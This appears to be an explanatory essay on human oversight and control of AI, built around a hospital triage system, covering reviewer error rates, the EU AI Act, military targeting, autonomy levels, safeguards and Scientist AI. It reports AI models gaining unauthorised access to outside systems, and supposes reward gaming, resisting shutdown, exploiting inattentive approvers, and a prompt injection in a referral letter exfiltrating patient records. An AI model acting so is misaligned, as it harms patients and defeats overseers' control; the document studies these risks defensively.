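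People may also feel less responsible when they have no real options. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Compared with participants who had a meaningful choice, those who had none felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash.

### What the nurse needs

Tracking and tracing apply to everyone from the designers to the users. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the person assigned to watch the system. They see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

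*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference. If the nurse moves a patient up and the software moves the patient down again a minute later, she only seems to have this power. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to see a risk and avert it. The nurse needs to know that a seasonal farm worker's low score may reflect missing records, but she doesn't need to understand the model's mathematics.

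*Self-control* means being able to choose an action and carry it through. Lack of sleep or boredom can remove it. After ten hours of approving rankings that are nearly always right, few people could still check each one attentively. *Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risks while giving other interests appropriate weight. A nurse who moves foreigners down the queue out of prejudice lacks fitting intentions, but may still meet the other three conditions.

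Sterz and colleagues argue that someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so they summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". A hospital therefore can't fairly blame a nurse for an error if it gave her no means of noticing or preventing it.

Whether human control is effective depends largely on how managers organise the work. If they judge nurses by how quickly the queue moves, a nurse who stops to question an AI system's ranking hurts her own evaluation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that overriding a system should not harm a person's career. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can either strengthen or weaken human control. Having to explain her decisions may make a nurse more careful, but if she must file a report only when she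 overrides the system, she may let a doubtful ranking stand.

A hospital can meet the conditions for the nurse but not those for the system. An alert, well-trained nurse might correct every obvious mistake while the software still balances pain against risk in a way that nobody in the district chose. Or doctors who understand the software might set its priorities carefully, but the nurse on duty is too tired to notice that it has stopped working.

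### Oversight beyond the bedside

Some faults are invisible to any one nurse, however good her working conditions. If the system ranks farm workers slightly too low on average, no single case will look wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides oversight into at least three layers. In the *real-time* layer, someone corrects or stops individual outputs before they do harm. In the *systemic* layer, people study results over days or weeks and may retrain or redesign the system. In the *compliance* layer, someone enforces regulations and contracts.

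Their medical example is software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist overrides a false alarm, a safety officer looks for patterns in the errors, and a committee can restrict the software to certain patients. At the hospital, the nurse would oversee the software in real time. An analyst could compare waiting times for farm workers and other patients each month, and a compliance officer could check whether the company had changed the software without notice.

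The compliance layer matters most for the district because that is where someone enforces the conditions that residents set. If the compliance officer reports only to the hospital's director, the council may never hear that the hospital has broken a condition. The council could require her to report to it directly and give her the power to suspend the system.

Adding overseers does not always improve oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the oversight to the other. AI agents are also hard to oversee, because checking every action would defeat the purpose of using them. Baum and colleagues propose that people set the agent's limits in advance, including when it must hand over to a human, and inspect its record afterwards.

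### When a reviewer adds errors

Suppose the ranking system makes 400 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A reviewer checks all of them and corrects 12 of the errors (60 per cent). But she also wrongly overturns about 15 of the 380 sound recommendations (4 per cent). Her review therefore raises the number of errors from 20 to about 23.

These figures are invented, but the calculation applies to any reviewer. She reduces the total only if she corrects more errors than she creates. Here she corrects 12, so she breaks even if she wrongly overturns 12 of the 380 sound recommendations, or about 3.2 per cent. In general, if *e* is the AI's error rate and *c* is the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, her rate of wrong overrides must stay below

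c × e ÷ (1 − e)

The limit becomes stricter as the AI improves. If the system made only 4 errors in 400 recommendations, the same reviewer would help only if she overturned fewer than 0.6 per cent of the sound ones. If it made 80 errors, she could overturn almost 15 per cent of the sound ones and still help.

She could also check fewer cases. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could preselect outputs for review. Suppose it flags 60 of the 400 recommendations, and these include 15 of the 20 errors:

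| | No reviewer | Reviewer checks all 400 | Reviewer checks 60 flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors that remain | 20 | 8 | 11 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 0 | 15.2 | 1.8 |
| Total | 20 | 23.2 | 12.8 |

Checking fewer cases gives a much better result here, but only because the software flags most of its own mistakes. If it rates its mistakes about farm workers as high-confidence, it won't flag those cases.

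Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. If the reviewer's corrections mostly help patients with heart attacks, and her mistakes mostly move patients with sprained ankles up the queue, 23 errors with her may be better than 20 without her. In the first example, she does more good than harm if the errors she removes are on average at least 1.27 times as serious as the ones she adds. The hospital therefore has to decide how bad each kind of error is before it can judge whether oversight works.

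*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination was less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and more accurate than the people alone when it wasn't. Wilson and colleagues suggest that better models may therefore lead to poorer outcomes. The review doesn't establish that, because a nurse with an excellent system could do worse than the system alone and still do better than she did before she had it.

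### The European Commission's experiment

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the Commission's researchers (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. They recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

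Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair one and a third had a generic one. Those with an AI saw how it graded each applicant and why, and the researchers told them whether relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

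Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following whichever AI they had.

Oversight did not prevent discrimination. Without AI, participants tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the bias against men but did not reduce bias based on nationality. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, rather than *automation bias*, a tendency to accept it too easily. Yet participants still absorbed some of the generic AI's prejudices, so people can reject much of an AI's advice and still follow advice they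 should have rejected.

The experiment was artificial, since real recruiters meet candidates and don't hire them to add up numbers. But interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that real workplaces have their own problems. The professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted more guidance on when to override an AI and more feedback on whether they had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough, and recommends clear guidelines, continuous monitoring of outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance. At the hospital, the analyst in the systemic layer would do much of this work, rather than the nurse.

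### Where oversight has failed and where it has worked

Doctors often make the opposite mistake to the Commission's recruiters and trust AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. On those 12, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Real products may err less often, but rarer errors could be harder to notice.

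Other medical studies have similar findings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly, but wrong advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level. Explaining the AI's reasoning may not solve the problem. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that doctors who received a biased answer from a language model often failed to improve or got worse, and that showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect.

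In other cases, people caught the errors. Sterz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of staff who used a risk score to screen reports of child maltreatment. A technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool. One likely difference from the mammogram experiment is that these staff could compare the score with what they had learned from the call. The radiologists were judging difficult images, after ten cases that had taught them to trust the advice.

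A triage nurse is in some ways closer to the maltreatment staff, because she can see that a patient is grey and sweating. She loses this advantage if the hospital moves her to an office where she sees only the screen. She may also make better use of what she observes if she forms her own view before she sees the ranking. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case first partly counters their tendency to defer to the AI's answer, although people then like the system less. They also report that practising on known errors can help people spot errors later.

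In another approach, the software produces a short list of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the list has only one answer, the software decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. On some tasks, this made the combined decisions more accurate. The hospital's software might give the nurse a choice between level 2 and level 3. But it would also decide the clear cases without her, and the district would have to authorise this autonomous operation separately.

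Training against prejudice may help a little. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington laboratory study of hiring in which bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious bias. Training in how AI works may also help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that in one trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. It adds that other studies suggest doctors benefit more when they also receive AI training.

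Checking everything an AI does works badly under time pressure. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases.

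It is uncertain how far any of this applies to a working hospital. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), experiments on oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, and much of the other literature is conceptual. Behaviour can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A six-month trial at the hospital might therefore be a misleading guide to how staff behave in the third year.

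### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
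- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 also requires whoever uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, these rules cover causal power and epistemic access fairly well. Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act about fitting intentions, and criticise Article 14 for mixing vague requirements with very specific ones. They also think it odd that the article singles out automation bias, since tiredness, motivation and many other biases also matter. The Commission's own experiment supports this last criticism, because its participants mostly had the opposite problem.

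Article 14 does not apply yet. The Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including triage of emergency patients, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. If the hospital were in the EU, its date could depend on how the law classifies the ranking system. The district can write the same requirements into its contract now.

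### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

Ben Green objects that oversight policies legitimize flawed algorithms even though there is little evidence that people can oversee them effectively. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the person who should have caught it.

Wilson and colleagues call publicity that relies on this false reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They also identify a legal incentive for it. Some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so an organisation might avoid them by adding a reviewer who rarely changes anything. A hospital that made its night nurse press "confirm" on every ranking could claim that a human had made each decision.

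Sterz and colleagues reply that critics should not dismiss oversight before specifying what would make it effective. People do sometimes catch errors, and a hospital can use the four conditions to find out whether its nurses are likely to. This is a good answer to the claim that oversight never works, but Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that it works before they rely on it. The two positions are compatible if the hospital tests its oversight before it signs the contract.

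*Better together* (2025) instead defends involving people in AI decisions as a normative and political choice. A society might keep human overseers even if machines could do the job. For example, residents might think a person should be the one to tell a frightened patient to wait. That is a respectable reason to employ a nurse at the front desk, but it isn't evidence that she will catch the software's mistakes, and the board shouldn't present it as evidence.

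An analyst with six months of records can find a bias that the nurse couldn't, so the case for oversight doesn't rest entirely on her. But Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they can't prevent. An analyst whose reports nobody acts on is in that position too.

Green's criticism is therefore strongest against promises of oversight that nobody has tested. The board could test the nurses' oversight by giving them several hundred past cases with known outcomes, including some in which the system was wrong, and counting both the errors they correct and the errors they introduce. If the nurses make the results worse, the hospital can change the screen, the training or the selection of cases and test again. If none of these changes works, the board has to judge the ranking system as though no one were checking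 it.

### A thousand targets in a day

The same questions arise in war, with much more at stake. Maven is an AI targeting system from the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

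The causes of the Minab strike are in dispute. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June 2026, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

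One officer approving a thousand targets in 24 hours, without sleeping, would have had about 86 seconds for each. Twenty officers working in parallel around the clock could have spent almost half an hour on each, and analysts may have prepared many of the targets long before. The pace alone doesn't prove that the approvals were a formality, but anyone who relies on the final human decision as a safeguard should be able to say how many people made these decisions and how long they had.

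Even half an hour may not help if the information is wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracking with a method for detecting whether children are present at a target. The method must report children if and only if they are there. A file that describes a building as it was years ago fails this test, and an officer who reads it carefully will approve the strike with more confidence. If outdated intelligence was the cause at Minab, the failure came before the final decision. If officers relied too much on the AI, they lacked epistemic access or had stopped using it. If someone saw a warning and ignored it, the fault may lie with that person's intentions, or with a chain of command in which a warning could not stop a strike.

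Scholars disagree about whether a person must approve each attack shortly before it happens. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, thinks a person must. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's argument that commanders can keep enough control by following proper targeting procedures before they deploy a weapon. They agree that control need not come at the last moment, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, whether it could comply with the law where it is deployed, the risk of enemy tampering and whether staff could deactivate it in time. Few commanders may be able to do that without much better training.

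"A human makes the final decision" could therefore describe a careful officer who rejects one target in five, or an exhausted one who has never rejected any. To tell which was the case at Minab, investigators would need to know who approved the strike, what that person could see, and what would have happened if they had refused.

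## Can AI be kept from acting autonomously?

A nurse who oversees the ranking system tries to catch its mistakes. The hospital could also make some mistakes impossible, for example by giving the software no way to assign a bed. People who want to keep AI from acting on its own often have a restriction like this in mind. There are several kinds of restriction, and they fail in different ways.

### Five roles for the nurse

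Feng and colleagues, whose definition of an agent came up earlier, grade an AI system's autonomy by what its user still does. The hospital could run the same model at any of their five levels:

| Level and user's role | How the hospital's system would work | What the nurse can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The screen shows a ranking, and the nurse calls every patient | Everything, since the software only suggests |
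| 2. Collaborator | The software books X-rays for minor injuries while the nurse assesses everyone else | Take over any of its tasks at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The software runs the queue and asks the nurse about things it can't observe, such as whether a patient looks grey | Answer, object or pause it, but not reorder the queue herself |
| 4. Approver | The software calls patients and assigns beds, and stops only when it is stuck or before certain actions, such as sending someone home | Approve or reject those actions |
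| 5. Observer | The software does everything | Read the log and switch it off |

Software that only advises is at level 1. Autonomous operation begins at level 2, called "collaborator", because the software books X-rays without asking. A district that forbids autonomous operation has therefore also forbidden level 2, despite its friendly name. The overnight system that residents voted for in the earlier example would be at level 4 if it ever has to wait for a person, and at level 5 otherwise.

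A contract that gives only a level number could mislead the district, because scales define their levels differently. On a scale by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent describe, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and helps only when a person asks. At Feng's level 3, the human is the consultant and the software leads. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so "the user approves every action" might mean that one program approves another's actions.

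A higher level of autonomy usually requires more caution. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting an organisation's own agents by risk, uses the five levels and sets stricter controls for the higher ones. But the difference in risk between two levels can be small. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only one simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none.

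### Giving the software nothing to act with

The simplest safeguard is to give the software no means of acting. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into the model, the instructions and guardrails it works under, the tools it can use and the environment it runs in. Without tools, Anthropic's model Claude can read a receipt but can't file the expense claim. Similarly, if the hospital's software isn't connected to the paging system, it can't page a doctor. The safeguard works even if the nurse is tired and the company trained the model poorly.

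The safeguard works only if the software really is cut off. A technician might leave a connection open by mistake, or an update might add one. Anthropic's Claude models have also gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations, in four incidents that the company examines in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Four incidents show little about how often a triage program would do anything similar, but they are a good reason not to assume software is isolated just because its operators believe it is. The hospital should have someone other than the supplier check what the software can connect to, and check again after every update.

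### Limiting permissions

Even a system that only ranks patients has to read their records, so the hospital must give it some permissions. Users can set each type of action Claude takes to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". The hospital could similarly let its software read blood pressures, require approval before it pages a doctor and block it from changing a prescription.

This rules out the blocked actions, but it assumes that the allowed ones are harmless in combination. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, warn that operations that seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways. For example, the hospital might let the software read psychiatric notes and text relatives about waiting times. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but with both, the software could tell a man's family about an illness he has kept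 from them.

Permissions can also fail if the software can ignore them. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material that an agent has to process. A referral letter might contain an instruction to send patient records to an outside address. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such attacks, monitors for them and has outsiders try to break its defences, but says that even together these safeguards "are not a guarantee".

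The hospital therefore needs to know whether a "block" is an instruction to the model or a barrier outside it. A model instructed never to send records elsewhere might be tricked into sending them. If separate software prevents all outgoing connections, the records stay in the hospital even if the model is tricked.

### Approving every action

Requiring a person to approve every action keeps the system at level 1, but this safeguard works only if the person considers each request. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. Feng and colleagues worry that an agent with aims of its own could exploit this by gradually getting an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. A nurse who approves an AI's actions needs the same time, knowledge and power to refuse as one who checks its rankings.

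Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise agents outside the laboratory. It draws on millions of interactions, including many with Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted, and this median hardly changed over several months. But the longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

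By default, users of Claude Code must approve each action, but they can turn this off. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

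Anthropic argues that governments should not require people to approve every action an AI agent takes, because such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would rather ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. One alternative to approving each action is Claude Code's Plan Mode, in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan before the agent starts.

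The study supports this argument only partly. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people let it do more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures less favourably, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They leave about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes they miss. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

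Anthropic warns that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and review code before releasing it. In a broader sample of actions by agents built on its models, nearly half were in software engineering, and it judged only 0.8 per cent of all the sampled actions to be irreversible. But in an emergency department, a three-hour wait for a patient with a heart attack can't be undone. The hospital could reasonably keep individual approval for a few serious actions, such as sending someone home, and let the nurse supervise routine ones more loosely. It should also prevent staff from switching off these approvals, since so many of Claude Code's users switched off theirs.

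### Forbidding autonomous use by law

A legal ban applies to the hospital as well as the software. It can forbid the night manager to connect the ranking to the paging system, even if that would be technically easy. But a ban doesn't physically prevent anything, so it depends on officials being able to define the forbidden use, discover violations and punish them.

Each part of that assumption can be wrong. The word "agent" has no standard definition, so a ban should name the forbidden actions, such as assigning a bed without a person's approval. Inspectors can't discover a violation if the hospital keeps no record of whether the nurse or the software assigned each bed. And a fine smaller than the cost of a night nurse may not deter the hospital.

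A law can also require less human control than residents expect. A system that assigned beds all night without anyone using its override button could still meet the EU AI Act's design rules on human oversight.

Liability for negligence is another legal tool. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if an AI's safeguards are easy to get around and better ones were feasible, the design was unreasonable. It applies the Hand formula, a test from American law under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if

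cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

Suppose a barrier between the software and the paging system costs $5,000, and without it there is a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $10,000, which is more than the barrier costs, so leaving it out would be negligent. People usually have to guess the probability, but *Operational Agency* suggests that an AI system's own risk assessments could supply it. A court would normally make this comparison only after someone had suffered harm, though a supplier may install the barrier sooner for fear of a lawsuit.

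### The case for AI without goals

All four safeguards restrict a system that might otherwise act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) instead propose building AI that has no goals to pursue. They call it "Scientist AI" because it would try to understand the world rather than change it.

Bengio and colleagues worry mainly that an agent can pursue a badly specified goal in harmful ways. For example, if the hospital rewarded an agent for short waiting times, it might learn to mark patients as seen before anyone examines them. Almost any goal also gives a capable agent a reason to avoid being switched off and to gain more control, since both help it succeed. They think that with sufficiently capable agents, this could lead to a permanent loss of human control or even human extinction. They accept that nobody knows how likely this is, but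 argue that risks this severe call for precaution.

They identify three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. A system needs all three to be dangerous in this way, so removing one should prevent most kinds of loss of control. Scientist AI would keep its intelligence but have no goals, and it could act only by answering questions with probabilities. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

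Under this definition, even a simple classifier has a preference if its designers give one type of answer extra weight. The hospital's system would have such a preference if the company had trained it to treat a missed heart attack as ten times worse than a false alarm. A Scientist AI would only report the chance of a heart attack, say 8 per cent, and people would decide how much that should count. That would suit the district, since the company would no longer build this value judgement into the product.

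Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for agents by estimating whether a proposed action would cause harm. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well. Under one, moving a patient to a corridor bed carries a 20 per cent risk of serious harm, and under the other it carries none. Scientist AI would average them:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0% = 10%

If the hospital's limit were 1 per cent, the guardrail would block the move, but an AI that relied only on the more reassuring theory would allow it.

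*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the safety argument mathematically. In its design, training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. The design also separates claims from facts. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the predictor would take a company's statement that its product is safe as evidence that the company said so, and judge separately whether the statement is true. *AI Safety* also recommends combining Scientist AI with independent controls.

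The main result is an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If possible predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of training a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million, but these numbers are invented and the real ones are unknown. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because training does not favor those errors. The inequality is a theorem, but it is reassuring only if both arguments are right.

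The result also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, prompt injection or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. The 2026 paper specifies how the predictor's training data should separate claims from facts, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. Scientist AI is still a research programme, so a hospital couldn't yet specify it in a contract.

Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, make a narrower demand. They would allow agents with some autonomy but oppose *fully* autonomous ones, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. They reviewed products and research in terms of 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up more control. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported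 more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the error by checking other warning systems.

They say they found no clear benefit of full autonomy, although in their own analysis helpfulness and efficiency can increase with autonomy. Their definition would also miss some uses that worry residents. Software that assigned beds all night using a fixed set of functions would not be fully autonomous in their sense, because it would not write code. But it would be at level 5 on Feng's scale if the nurse could only watch it and switch it off.

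### Advice that steers, and users who want more

One objection to non-agentic AI is that a system can do a lot of harm just by giving advice. The software in the mammogram experiment only made suggestions, but the radiologists made far more mistakes when those suggestions were wrong. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky as evidence that an AI that only answers questions could still manipulate people. One proposed remedy is to limit the AI to yes-or-no answers, but this would also make it much less useful.

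A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If the software predicts that a patient will leave before a doctor sees him, the nurse may stop looking for him, and he leaves. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the AI to predict what would happen if its prediction had no effect. Their 2026 version lets the AI take its own influence into account. If more than one prediction would come true once announced, separate software selects one using explicit criteria that people can audit. This makes hidden manipulation less likely, but somebody still has to choose the criteria, which at the hospital would affect which patients get attention.

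The other reply is that users have good reasons to add autonomy. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal acknowledges that people could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal and automatically carrying out its answers. At the hospital, a clerk might write a short script that calls whoever is at the top of the screen, because the department is short of nurses at three in the morning and the top name is nearly always right. Feng and colleagues accept that human involvement sometimes makes results worse, as the earlier example of the reviewer who added errors showed. Competition with hospitals that have already automated would add to the pressure.

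Non-agentic design is still useful because a system with no goals of its own removes one source of danger, even if people later misuse it. The clerk's script is also easier to find and delete than a goal hidden inside a model. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that technical measures aren't enough without laws and other social controls.

### What the impossibility proof rules out

If a computer could test any AI system and certify it as harmless, the district might not need any of these safeguards. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no such universal test can exist. Their proof works by contradiction:

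1. Suppose a checker could take any program and any input, and always determine correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program, T. Write a new program that runs T and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T finishes.
4. The checker could therefore determine whether any such program finishes or runs forever.
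5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this for every program. So the checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody could guarantee that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, would stay contained. They assume it could run any possible program and would take in the state of the whole world.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replies in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the proof that superintelligence cannot be contained concerns *arbitrary* programs, while engineers build particular ones. No method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, we can predict what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Engineers could also design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs.

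Alfonseca and colleagues accept that mathematical checking works for restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling, but they doubt that a superintelligence restricted in this way could still solve the problems people want it for. Their doubt doesn't apply to the hospital's software, because it has only one job and engineers can build it so that it always finishes in a fixed number of steps.

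The proof also allows a checker that sometimes returns an inconclusive result. The district could refuse every system that such a checker failed to clear. It would reject some harmless products, but it wouldn't have to accept any whose limits nobody could demonstrate.

Engineers can demonstrate a specific limit, such as "this software can't assign a bed", but they can't prove in the same way that its rankings will never hurt anyone, because that depends on medicine, which patients arrive and what the nurse does with the list.

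### What to ask of a supplier

The board therefore shouldn't ask the company to promise that the system is safe in every respect. It could reasonably ask for guarantees that someone can check:

- The software can't page a doctor, assign a bed or send a patient home unless a human member of staff approves.
- Barriers outside the model enforce these limits, and the hospital can switch the system off without the company's help.
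- No update gives the software new tools or permissions until the hospital has agreed to them.
- The hospital keeps a complete log of what the software did and who approved it.
- The company promptly reports any case, at any customer, in which the software exceeded its limits.

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and an independent body would test it. A new tool or a different environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it. Such certificates would suit a hospital that rents frequently updated software.

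Their proposed test is less suitable because it measures how much human help an agent needs to succeed at its tasks. An agent that assigned beds badly without asking anyone might need a lot of help to succeed, and so receive a reassuringly low autonomy level. The hospital could run a simpler test on a copy of its own systems. Testers would enter patient data from a busy night, leave every request for approval unanswered until morning, and check that the software had paged nobody and assigned no beds.

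The company can't guarantee that its model will resist every hidden instruction, or that the hospital's staff will never automate what the contract leaves to a nurse. The hospital has to prevent that automation itself. If the log shows a call to each patient within a second of the ranking changing, all night long, the clerk has probably written a script to make the calls.

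## What authority do Indigenous peoples have over AI?

The hospital's board can write conditions into a contract because the company wants to sell it something. A company that trains a model on an Indigenous language may not need a contract, since it can copy texts and recordings from the internet. But Indigenous peoples can appeal to a UN declaration on their rights.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Indigenous Peoples’ self-determination* (2026), the International Federation of Social Workers' Indigenous Commission wants each nation to decide "if, how, when, and for what purposes" it uses AI. The Commission thinks AI can benefit everyone if others respect that right and humans control AI so that it can't act independently. It also stresses that there is no single Indigenous view of AI. Some people see AI as a way to save languages or find work, while some experts the Commission cites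 warn against handing over any data.

### The UN Declaration

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007 by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four later endorsed it. Article 3 gives Indigenous peoples the right of self-determination in almost the same words that the two human rights covenants use for all peoples. Article 4 adds a right to autonomy or self-government in their "internal and local affairs". Whether a village school uses a chatbot is plausibly a local affair. It is harder to call a model that a foreign company trains on the village's language a local affair, though that model may matter more than the school's chatbot.

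Under Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, Indigenous peoples have the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions and literatures, and their intellectual property over them. The article doesn't mention data or AI, but a recorded story is part of an oral tradition.

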